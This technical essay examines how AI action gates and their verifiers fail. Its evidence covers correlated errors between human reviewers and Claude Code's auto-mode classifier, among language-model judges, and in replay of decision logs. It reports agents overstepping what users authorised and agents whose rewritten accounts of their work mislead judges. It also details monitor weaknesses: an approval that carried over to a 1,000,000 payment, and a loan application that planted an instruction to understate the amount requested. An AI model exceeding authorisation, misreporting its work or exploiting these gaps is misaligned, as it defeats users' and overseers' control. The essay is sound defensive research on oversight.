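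A low correlation between two checkers' errors is weak evidence that they are independent when one misses far more than the other, because *r* can't get close to 1 in that case. People missed 86% of the commands and the classifier missed 11%, so even if people had missed everything the classifier missed, *r* would have been only 0.14. The measured correlation was about 0.09.

The share of one checker's misses that the other catches is more informative. The classifier caught 800 of the people's 910 misses (88%), close to its overall rate of 89%. But people were much less useful as a check on the classifier. If they had reviewed only the commands it allowed, the share of dangerous commands getting through would have fallen from 11.0% to 10.4%.

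This last result depends on just six commands and unusual conditions. The testers weren't working on their own code, and they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so a person who sees fewer prompts might do better. Because every command in the comparison was dangerous, the study gives no false alarm rates. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few, the study contains much less independent evidence than 1,053 trials suggest.

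Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it makes the classifier and published the study to support turning auto mode on by default. An outside research vendor recruited the testers and recorded their decisions, but the published account is Anthropic's.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers encountered shared errors long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. Those who predicted the method's reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently.

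*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. They ran every program on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

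Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, there would be about 126 such cases, calculated from the individual failure rates. The test statistic for the difference was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same cases. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program from California failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently at their observed rates, they probably wouldn't have failed together even once.

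Some of the students had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when the computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame for either mistake. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they add that programs also failed together because the same inputs triggered different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code.

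Checkers with nothing in common can have correlated errors because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of all cases are easy and two checkers never miss them, while each independently misses 20% of the hard ones. Each checker then misses 10% of all cases and both miss the same 2%, which gives an error correlation of 0.11.

Knight and Leveson rejected independence of failures only for the problem they tested, and didn't claim that N-version programming never works. Their reply cites a NASA experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs that also rejected independence. It also reports that in their own experiment a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while a majority of three failed on 0.004%. If failures had been independent, the rate for three programs would have been about 0.0001% (calculated from the 0.07% average), so redundancy helped a lot, but much less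 than it would have with independent failures.

### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on their errors.

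This measure doesn't work for gates that can only allow or deny. If two such gates are both wrong about a request, they must have given the same verdict, so they would always score 100%. The relevant measure is how often both are wrong about the same request.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure that does apply. It takes the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, and subtracts the overlap expected from their accuracy:

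*k* = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong in 82% of cases. If the observed overlap is 90%, *k* is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. For models with equal error rates, *k* equals the error correlation *r*. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the probabilities the models assign to their answers and distinguishes between wrong answers. By that measure, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

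Goel and colleagues also found that models judged models similar to themselves more generously. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges favoured similar models even after adjustment for accuracy. Barring models from judging their own work therefore doesn't remove the bias.

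Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured error correlation directly, among judges that chose the better of two responses. They created ten judges by giving each of five open-weight models two different prompts. The average correlation was 0.21. To express this as a number of independent judges, they use

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

which is about 3.5 for ten judges. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so by this formula the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

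A low average correlation can also hide a shared weakness. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers so that a group of judges with the same bias would be wrong together. As they changed more answers, the majority verdicts became less accurate, but the average correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. A company that looked only at the average would have thought its judges were becoming more independent.

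A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two *decision models*, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. Three ordinary language-model judges repeated 96.0% of the most confident errors made by one of these models, Jev, compared with an expected 50.3% based on how often the judges gave the same wrong answers elsewhere. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

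Some of these repeated errors may not be real errors. On items that several people had rated, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. The excess over the expected rate was also smaller, between 9 and 34 percentage points, when Rao and Callison-Burch looked at all of Jev's errors on graded criteria instead of only the most confident ones. Their results still give a company little reason to expect that a verifier will make different mistakes just because it works differently.

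### Does a different provider help?

Studies disagree about whether models from different companies share fewer errors. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) paired agents that used the same model, models from the same vendor, or models from different vendors. In one same-model arrangement, both agents failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed, which implies an error correlation of about 0.9. The first agent handed its work to the second in that arrangement, so its failure could affect the second, but the study also found strong correlation between agents that worked separately.

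The association between failures was weakest for agents from different vendors working separately. Even then, the odds that one agent failed were 18.5 times higher if the other had failed. If those agents failed about as often as the same-model pair, their error correlation would be about 0.6. Using different vendors therefore seems to reduce correlated errors, but most of the correlation remains.

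Hossain and colleagues found no benefit from using frontier judges from different providers. Those judges had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Among the open-weight judges, those from the same model family had slightly lower error correlation on one dataset and higher correlation on another.

The studies may conflict largely because they compare different things. The 90% figure comes from two agents running the same model, whereas the Gemini judges were three different models from one company. Using a different model instead of a second copy can therefore help a lot, even if choosing one from another company adds little. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

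Kim and colleagues' results suggest another part of the explanation, which is that accurate models tend to share errors. On the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On the smaller one, where many of the models are proprietary, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, while two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair (calculated from the reported results). Switching from one company's leading model to another's changes the provider but keeps the high accuracy that tends to go with shared errors.

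A weaker model may be only a slightly better partner for a frontier judge, even if their errors are less correlated. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a frontier judge and an open-weight judge had an average error correlation of 0.07, but the open-weight judges were wrong 34% of the time and the frontier judges 11%. By the formula for joint errors, a frontier judge and an open-weight judge would both be wrong on about 4.8% of cases, compared with about 5.3% for two frontier judges. The weaker judge's extra errors almost cancel the benefit of the lower correlation, and it would also dispute many more correct verdicts.

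The choice of reviewing model also matters more than whether it differs from the model it reviews. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared six arrangements in which one model reviewed another's work. The reviewers found 35% to 58% of factual errors and 9% to 31% of errors that depended on the operational context.

### Which separations have evidence behind them

Good evidence supports changing what the verifier sees and what question it answers, although most of it comes from tasks other than gating. MirageCheck, for example, reduced misses without changing the model, though it also raised false alarms. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that the same model can do better as a verifier because it can compare several attempts and investigate where they differ, concentrate on one claim, and look up a source the original attempt overlooked.

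Sharing information can also undo the benefit of using a different model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a coordinator can spread one false premise to all its workers, and recommends recording which workers see the raw output and which see only summaries. If the office agent's gate gives its verifier a note reading "no recipient named", the verifier may accept Thursday's denial no matter which company built it. This effect is inferred from the design, not measured, but a company can easily guard against it by giving the verifier the original message.

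There is also good evidence for using a different model instead of a second copy of the same one. The evidence for using a model from a different provider is mixed, and Rao and Callison-Burch's results are evidence against relying on a different design.

Separate training data plausibly makes a verifier more independent, but this is hard to test because most developers don't disclose what data they used. Data can also connect models from different companies. Perplexity built the Decider on a Qwen model, and the Decider's training code uses an OpenAI model to label synthetic examples. One of the judges that repeated the Decider's errors was another OpenAI model, from the same generation as the labeling model.

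No study seems to have measured how separate incentives or owners affect a verifier's errors. The argument for them is that a company with a stake in the result can influence which cases it tests and which figures it publishes. An outside organisation can also keep test cases secret. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that Anthropic's classifier missed, Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen, and it caught about half of those the earlier version had missed. This is evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Apollo had shared. But the benefit came from withholding information, which a separate team inside Anthropic could also have done.

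Since none of these separations guarantees different errors, a company should measure the overlap on its own cases. This requires many known faults. If two checkers each miss 10% of 100 faults, the expected number of joint misses is one at *r* = 0 and about three at *r* = 0.21, a difference too small to detect reliably. With 1,000 faults, the expected numbers are 10 and 29. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Most gates make mistakes often enough to measure, but for the rarest and most harmful mistakes, a company should assume that its verifier will repeat some of the gate's misses.

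## Verifiers that recompute decisions from records

When a gate is a program that applies written conditions, a verifier can check its decisions by *replay*. The verifier applies the same version of the rule to the facts the gate had and compares the result with the recorded verdict. Replay covers the decisions the gate made in real use, and it doesn't require writing matched cases or using another model.

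Replay resembles an older idea in computer science, the *certifying algorithm*, which returns each answer with a proof that a much simpler program can check. For example, a program might report that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 is 12, and add that 12 = 84 − 2 × 36. A checker confirms that 12 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 36 must then divide 12 too, so no common divisor is larger, and the user doesn't have to trust the program that found it. *ZeroGate* cites a related idea in access control, Appel and Felten's *Proof-Carrying Authentication*, in which a small checker can validate the evidence presented. For replay itself, *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) cites PeerReview, a 2007 system that reran the logs of distributed computers against a reference program.

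A gate can attach similar evidence to its verdicts. Evidence for a denial need only show that one condition failed, while evidence for an allow must show that every condition held. Anyone can check the equation about 84 and 36 with arithmetic alone, but a record stating that a file holds no customer data is only as reliable as whatever inspected the file.

### How replay works

For the office agent, replay would take six steps:

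1. Fix the rule version. Every decision record names the version in force at the time, and the company keeps the old versions.
2. Record the facts before the effect. The gate stores the request, what it concluded about the recipient and the file, and its verdict. Only then does it release the message.
3. Chain and authenticate the records. Each record includes a *hash* of the previous one, a short code computed from its contents, so altering or removing a record breaks the chain. A secret key prevents anyone without it from rebuilding the chain.
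4. Compute the decision again from the stored facts and rule.
5. Compare the result with the stored verdict.
6. Return *supported* if they agree, *violated* if they don't, and *unknown* if the evidence is incomplete.

The records of Monday's and Thursday's decisions might look like this:

| | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Rule version | 1 | 1 |
| User named the recipient | yes | no |
| File holds customer data | no | no |
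| Verdict | allow | deny |

Replay confirms both verdicts, because each follows from the facts in its own record, so it can't detect that those facts contradict each other. But the records show that the two decisions used the same rule and differed in one fact, so a person comparing them only has to check whether Thursday's message named a recipient.

Recording the rule version prevents a later edit from changing the meaning of old decisions. Arslan's system, which controls agents that handle payments, stores the version at the start of each task. A newer build that doesn't support that version will not interpret the record. Whenever the code changes, the system also reruns a collection of old histories to check that they still produce the same results, but this can catch only changes that affect those histories.

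If an agent acts before logging the action, a crash in between leaves no record of it. Arslan tested recovery by killing the coordinating program 144 times, at every step of 13 scenarios. Each time, the resumed task reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted one.

Chaining protects the middle of a log better than the end, because cutting off the latest records leaves a shorter chain with every link intact. Arslan's verifier at first accepted logs shortened this way, and the test suite missed the problem because it only removed records from the middle. An auditor can now require a signature over the log's list of contents, but whoever holds the key can still write a consistent false history. Arslan designed a remedy but didn't build it: depositing the latest hash with an outside party at intervals.

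### A rule with a running total

Some decisions depend on earlier ones, so a replay needs more than one record at a time. The gate built by Gao and colleagues is an example, because of the last of its three conditions on an outgoing message *e*:

- Recipient: *r*(*e*) = *s*. The message goes to *s*, the recipient named in the task.
- Content: *c*(*x*(*e*)) is true. The object *x*(*e*) passes the task's validator *c*, a program that checks whether it is the expected kind of document.
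- Running total: *n*(*ρ*) + *n*(*e*) ≤ *L*. The amount already allowed in this run, plus this message, stays within the limit *L*.

Suppose the task is to deliver one document, so *L* = 1. The agent delivers it to *s*, and the gate allows the message. The agent then receives a malicious instruction to send information about the user's computer to the same address. The gate denies this second message because it would raise the running total to 2, whereas a list of approved addresses would allow it.

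The gate also handles the reverse order. If the malicious message comes first over an encrypted connection, the gate can't read its content, so it defers. A deferred message doesn't count toward the total, so the real delivery can still go through.

The verifier needs the record of the delivery to replay the denial. Without it, the running total would start at zero and the extra message would seem to be within the limit. A missing record can therefore change the recomputed verdict on an intact one, so the chain is useful for more than exposing forgers.

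After a run, a separate program reports whether each condition held. It returns "violated" if an authenticated record shows a message that broke the condition, even if other records are missing, because one such message is enough to prove a breach. It returns "supported" only if the log is complete and contains the necessary evidence, since a missing record could show a breach. Otherwise, it returns "unknown".

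Gao and colleagues replayed 3,009 decisions from 246 runs and reproduced every verdict. They tested tampering on a separate set of 195 runs, for which they had kept the secret keys. The program never wrongly returned "supported" in 8,400 audits of logs that they had altered, cut short or mixed with records from other runs. It also never did so in 3,840 audits of otherwise intact logs, each with a single piece of evidence removed.

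A program that always answered "unknown" would also pass these tampering tests, so the verifier must also return "supported" for intact logs. It did so for every condition in the two logs from the paper's case study. The 8,400 audits are variations on 195 logs, so they provide less evidence than 8,400 independent trials would. If each log counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on the failure rate, and only for the kinds of tampering tested.

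A more important limitation is that the replay ran the gate's own code. The replay shows that the records were complete enough to reproduce the verdicts and that the code gives the same answer twice, but it would also reproduce a fault in the rule or the code. Suppose a programmer had written the last condition as *n*(*ρ*) ≤ *L*, forgetting to add the new message. With *L* = 1, the gate would allow a second message, and a replay with the same code would confirm that verdict.

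The actual gate doesn't have this fault. When Gao and colleagues gave it a delivery followed by an extra message to the same recipient, it denied the extra message. Their test had a known right answer, which a replay doesn't have.

### Approvals given in advance

A company can also use recomputation before an action to check whether an earlier approval still applies. In *ZeroGate*'s design, a reviewing service examines one exact action and signs a short-lived pass that works once. When the agent is ready to act, trusted software rebuilds the action from the outgoing request. The gate compares the rebuilt action with the one in the pass, checks the remaining conditions and marks the pass as used. For example, a company could review an upload before its scheduled release time, leaving only a brief check at release.

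*ZeroGate* claims that if the gate admits an action, a full review at that moment would allow it too. The claim runs in one direction, since the gate may refuse something that a full review would allow, such as an action whose pass has expired. It also depends on six assumptions, each of which can fail:

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The reviewer applied the policy correctly and the pass is authentic. | The signature is valid, but the reviewer made a mistake. |
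| The pass accounts for every fact that could change the decision. | The policy depends on an account balance that the pass omits. |
| The trusted software reports the real action and carries out exactly that action. | It checks one file and sends another. |
| The facts are current when the gate checks them. | Someone has withdrawn permission, but the gate's copy still shows it. |
| The remaining checks, such as the expiry time, are sound. | The gate's clock is wrong. |
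| The gate checks the pass, marks it as used and records the decision in one indivisible step. | Two offices keep separate lists of used passes, and each accepts a copy of the same pass. |

The assumption about current facts is especially easy to mistake for something the gate has checked. The pass carries a *digest* (a hash of the text) of the policy, and the gate compares this with the digest of its own copy. Suppose the office agent gets a pass to send the Q3 summary to Dana. At ten o'clock the company bans messages to Acme, but the update doesn't reach the gate. At five past ten, the gate lets the summary through because both digests were computed from the old policy and still match, although a full review would have blocked it.

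Matching digests prove only that two copies agree. A gate cut off from the source of the policy can't tell whether the policy has changed. It can accept the risk, refuse to act while disconnected, or rely on a guarantee that the policy will stay the same for a set period. *ZeroGate* doesn't implement such a guarantee and acknowledges that its software establishes agreement with the gate's stored copy of the facts, not with the current policy.

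Comparing the gate's decisions with those of the full review is circular unless someone specifies the review's decisions without consulting the gate. *ZeroGate*'s author wrote 73 scenarios with expected answers and adapted each to four settings, including payments and email. Five repetitions of each version produced 1,460 inputs, on which the gate's decision logic made no errors.

The tests detect missing checks. A version of the policy without the checks for current facts allowed 240 of the 1,360 inputs it should have stopped. A version without the check that the action was the approved one allowed 140. But the same author wrote the scenarios, the answers and the policy, so a misunderstanding of what the policy should require could affect all three. The scenarios also supplied the facts about whether the policy had changed, so they don't test whether a working gate would detect such a change.

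A defect found during development of *ZeroGate*'s gate shows how replay can miss a false record. The gate read the clock before waiting to write to the database, so it could accept a pass that expired during the wait. A replay using the recorded time would have confirmed the verdict. A test that held up the database until a pass expired caught the problem, and the gate now reads the clock after the wait.

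### Approvals that move to another request

Some verdicts depend on a person's answer, which a replay can't reproduce by asking again. Arslan's system stores the answer as one of the facts, together with the question and the grounds for the verdict. The replay then applies the rule to the stored answer.

Arslan tried this with a language model that assessed 50 invented loan applications for a lender with a limit of 5,000 euros. In one version, the model's instructions left out the limit, and the model approved six loans that exceeded it. An agent without the system paid out all six. With the system, a separate program refused them all, and an audit later reproduced all 178 of the run's gated verdicts. Arslan points out that a three-line check would have stopped the same loans, but the system adds a record from which someone else can work out why it refused them.

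While designing this experiment, Arslan found a fault that the audit had missed. An agent requested a payment of 100, and the gate referred the request to a person, who replied "ok for 100". The agent then changed the amount to 1,000,000, and the gate allowed the payment because the system had attached the approval to the attempt rather than the amount.

The audit recomputed each verdict from the facts in its record and found nothing wrong. The gate correctly referred the payment of 100, and the record for the payment of 1,000,000 did include an approval. The fault was in the relation between the two records, so an audit that checked one verdict at a time couldn't detect it. A gate that processes one case at a time can't detect its own flips for the same reason.

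Arslan changed the system to store the exact request awaiting a person's approval and to reject a later verdict on a different request. The audit now flags old logs in which the request changed. But further review found five ways around this fix, including recording an answer before anyone had asked the question. A replay therefore needs rules about how records must relate to each other, and it can't check a relation that nobody has specified. For the office agent, one such rule would be that a manager's approval of the Q3 summary can't authorise a different file.

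### What replay cannot reach

A replay recomputes the decision from the recorded facts without checking whether they are true. In one of Arslan's test applications, the applicant asked for 40,000 euros but included an instruction to report a smaller amount. The model declared 4,000, which was within the limit. When Arslan replaced the model that recommends approval with a program that approved everything, the system paid the 4,000 euros. The verdict was correct for the declared amount, so a replay would confirm it.

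Such errors may be much more common than faulty calculations. *FinVerify* sorted 190 failed runs by financial agents according to the earliest cause of the wrong answer. It attributed 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, 32 to a wrong definition, method or interpretation, and only two to arithmetic or accounting errors. Repeating the agents' calculations would have caught few of these failures. A language model did the sorting without human review, and the agents were answering financial questions rather than making gating decisions, so the proportions for a gate could be quite different.

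In *FinVerify*'s system, a language model extracts the figures and their context, but fixed checks decide whether to accept a claim, reject it or abstain. Only a proven violation leads to a rejection. The table compares the system's error rates with those of a language model acting as judge. Both sets of rates are calculated from the reported counts, excluding answers that contained no number, and an abstention counts as neither a miss nor a false alarm.

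| Task and evidence | Misses, fixed checks | False alarms, fixed checks | Misses, model judge | False alarms, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company subtotals, with official filings and formulas | 1% | 3% | 4% | 49% |
| Agents' financial analyses, with tables from filings | 11% | 39% | 63% | 7% |
| Questions about a passage and a table | 80% | 2% | 28% | 62% |

The judge didn't see the additional filings in the first two tasks, so the comparison favours the fixed checks there. The fixed checks accepted one of 96 wrong answers when they had official formulas, but 43 of 54 when they had only a passage and a table. The ability to abstain didn't prevent these errors, because a system abstains only when it lacks evidence that a designer told it to require. An answer can use a figure from the passage and correct arithmetic even though the question asked for a different figure.

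Replay also cannot check an action that left no record. Arslan's system can connect to an agent in two ways. In one, an intermediary holds the payment until the gate allows it. In the other, the agent's own program asks for permission and then makes the payment itself. If that program paid despite a refusal, the log would show only the refusal. Metere's comparison of approved actions with observed changes can reveal such a payment if someone observes every route the agent could use.

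A bad rule passes too, because replay checks only whether each verdict follows from the rule.

Replay is weakest when the gate's verdict comes directly from a language model. Running the model again may give a different verdict, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone altered the record. Arslan ran 50 applications through the same extraction prompt in separate runs, requesting the same random seed and temperature. One of the 50 outputs changed, though Arslan didn't check that the provider honoured the requested seed. The system therefore stores what the model wrote and replays only the fixed rules that act on it. For a gate that consists entirely of a model, this would confirm little more than that the verdict was copied down correctly.

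### An independently written replayer

Someone who hasn't seen the gate's code could write a second program from the written rule and run it on the same records. This could catch faults that rerunning the gate would repeat. For example, if the gate left the new message out of its running total, it would return "allow" where the second program returned "deny".

A disagreement can also reveal a gap in the rule. Suppose the rule allows "at most one message" but doesn't specify whether messages that the gate deferred count. Two programmers could both follow the text and still count differently. The company then has to decide what it meant, and it might never have noticed the gap if it had only rerun the original program.

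*ZeroGate* checks its gate with a partly independent verifier. Its author coded the full policy a second time, without using the gate's functions for checking and comparing actions, and the two versions agreed on all 1,460 test inputs. This is evidence against coding mistakes, but the paper acknowledges that the second version isn't an independent specification of the policy. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that even programs written by different people can share faults, so agreement doesn't prove that either program is right.

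The check is stronger if the rule itself comes from another source. In an example from *FinVerify*, a model reported that Texas Instruments had current assets of 8,946 million dollars. The checking system reconstructed this as the sum of four figures from the company's filing:

3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102 = 8,946.

The sum is correct, so repeating it would have confirmed the answer. But the formula in the company's filing includes a fifth figure, $4,804 million of inventory, which brings the total to $13,750 million. The checking system rejected the answer because it took the formula from the company instead of the model. Most gates have no official formula, but a company can ask the people who wrote the rule to decide a sample of records by hand, without seeing the gate's decisions.

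Ordinary records may contain few of the cases most likely to expose a fault. The running total was the deciding condition in only 73 of the 1,473 refusals that Gao and colleagues recorded. A tester should therefore add invented records near the limits, such as a message that uses up the allowance exactly, or one that arrives in the same second that a pass expires. Both programs can process these safely because a replay doesn't carry out actions.

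An independent replayer can also recompute some of the facts, if the company stores enough material. If the company keeps the Q3 summary itself, the replayer can search it again for customer names. A hash of the summary would show only whether the file has changed. The disputed fact in Thursday's record is harder to recompute, because the replayer has to determine whether "Dana at Acme needs the Q3 summary, pass it on" names a recipient.

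## Verifiers that use a second model

Fixed code can't reliably determine whether a message names a recipient. "Dana at Acme needs the Q3 summary, pass it on" and "Dana at Acme needs the Q3 summary, so I'd better finish it" begin with the same seven words, but only the first is a request for the agent to send something. When a rule depends on meaning or intent, someone has to interpret the text, and a company with thousands of decisions to check will usually want a language model to do it.

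The second model can check a single fact instead of judging the whole decision. For the office agent, it could answer only whether the user said who should receive the file. A program would put that answer in the decision record and recompute the verdict. If the result differs from the gate's verdict, the company knows which fact caused the difference.

The designer of such a check has to choose what the second model receives, what question it answers, whether it is shown earlier decisions, when it may abstain and what happens if it disagrees with the gate. Anthropic has documented most of these choices for Claude Code's auto mode, although it made them for a gate rather than a verifier.

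### Auto mode is a gate

In auto mode, a second model, the *classifier*, decides whether the coding agent's actions may run. Permission rules settle some actions first, and Claude Code allows most reading and most edits to project files without review. Nearly all other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. The classifier checks another model's work, but it is still a gate because it can block actions.

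Suppose a user asks Claude to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes. Claude tries to *force-push*, which overwrites the shared history of the code, and the classifier allows it. In another session, a user asks Claude to "tidy up the PR", Claude tries the same command on a similar branch, and the classifier blocks it. The classifier judges each action within its own session, so it doesn't compare the two decisions. To check its consistency, Anthropic would have to add a system that stores decisions from many sessions, finds matching ones, and compares their verdicts.

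| Choice | Auto mode's classifier | A consistency check on the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The current session | Two sessions that may match |
| Question | Did the user authorise this action? | Do the two cases differ in a fact that the rule depends on? |
| Earlier decisions | None from other sessions | Both verdicts, which a program compares after the model has answered |
| No answer | Claude Code blocks the action | The check reports "unknown" |
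| Disagreement | Claude looks for a safer way, and repeated blocks bring in the user | A person decides which verdict was wrong |

The model in the right-hand column doesn't need to see the verdicts. If it did see them, it might look for a difference that justifies them, as a gate might when reviewing its own flips.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action. It removes the tool results because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions.

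Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, which made the classifier worse at detecting *overeager* actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. When given only the tool calls, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic doesn't give figures for either comparison. Because the first test added the messages and tool results together, it doesn't show how much of the decline in detection came from the agent's messages.

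*Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides further evidence that an agent's account can mislead a judge. It reports cases in which model judges accepted an agent's rewritten account of its work even though the agent's actions were unchanged.

Withholding this material can remove context the classifier needs. If Claude cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether Claude found the name in a search or made it up. Similarly, if Claude asks in ordinary text whether to force-push and the user answers "yes", a classifier that receives only the user's side of the conversation can't determine what the user approved.

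Claude Code now gives the classifier some of the missing facts in other ways. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, the classifier also receives the project's standing instructions. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. If Claude tries to delete a folder using a variable whose value the classifier can't see, the classifier blocks the command, and Claude can try again with the exact path written out. In both cases, the classifier gets the fact without relying on the agent's description.

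A gate can also become inconsistent when it loses information. If a user tells Claude not to push any code, the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But it looks for that instruction in the conversation each time, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If the shortening removes the instruction, the classifier may allow a push it would have blocked earlier. A verifier that received only the shortened conversation would make the same mistake. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for restrictions that must always hold.

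### Two stages and 52 dangerous actions

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
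|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage sees only the actions that the first stage flags, so it can correct false alarms but can't catch what the first stage missed. These figures imply that it clears about 95% of the harmless actions it reviews and 11% of the overeager ones. For a coding tool, this is probably worthwhile, since blocking one harmless action in twelve would make auto mode almost unusable. A verifier that only writes reports could stop after the first stage if someone had time to read the extra flags.

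The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases. It corresponds to nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30% for the true miss rate on actions like these (by Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples). The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of cases, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs.

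The sample may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to detect.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier, which now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. After Anthropic gave it more context, including whether a code repository is public, its miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted, so the 7% shouldn't be treated as an update to the 17%.

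These are all error rates measured against labels, so they don't show the flip rate, which is how often the classifier would treat two matched actions differently.

### Approval of something else

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but mistook some evidence of approval for approval of that action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwrite shared history, and approval of a similar action earlier doesn't authorise the next one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it had found did more harm than good.

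The office agent's gate could make the same mistake. If on Monday a user approves sending Dana the Q3 summary, the gate might treat this as permission to send her the full sales ledger on Tuesday. Arslan's payment system could tie each approval to the exact request, but a conversation rarely contains an exact request, so a model has to decide what the user meant to approve.

A verifier should do better with a narrower question than "Did the user approve this?", which prompts the model to look for any sign of approval. It could instead ask for the words that approve the action, and then whether those words mention what makes it dangerous. Anthropic now applies a similar rule. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" isn't enough. An approval normally covers only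 one action.

The stricter rule should also make the classifier more consistent, because it leaves less to interpretation. But the classifier is still a model applying a written instruction, and only a test with matched cases would show how reliably it does so.

### Evidence about what an action does

A model can't judge an action correctly without the relevant facts. For example, the command `make clean && make` clears out old files and rebuilds a program, but a separate script in the project determines which files it deletes. It may delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another. An approver that reads only the command has to treat both cases the same way.

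*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to show the approver what a command does. Their system, CAPER, takes a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command in an isolated container, and gives a second model a short report of the effects. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The evaluation uses 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a *safe twin* with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The table shows how one approver, GPT-5.6 Luna, performed when given different material.

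| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

More conversation reduced harm, but it also made the approver block more of the safe twins, without making it better at telling them apart from the dangerous commands. Predicting the effects had the same drawback. The approver could both block dangerous commands and allow harmless ones only when it had the observed effects.

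The hidden harm in these tasks was always the loss of a file that nobody had asked to delete, which a verifier can recognise from the effects alone. In other tasks, the user may have asked for exactly that deletion, so the last row doesn't show that a verifier can ignore the user's request. A verifier also needs good judgement as well as evidence. With a weaker approver, observed effects cut the share of blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

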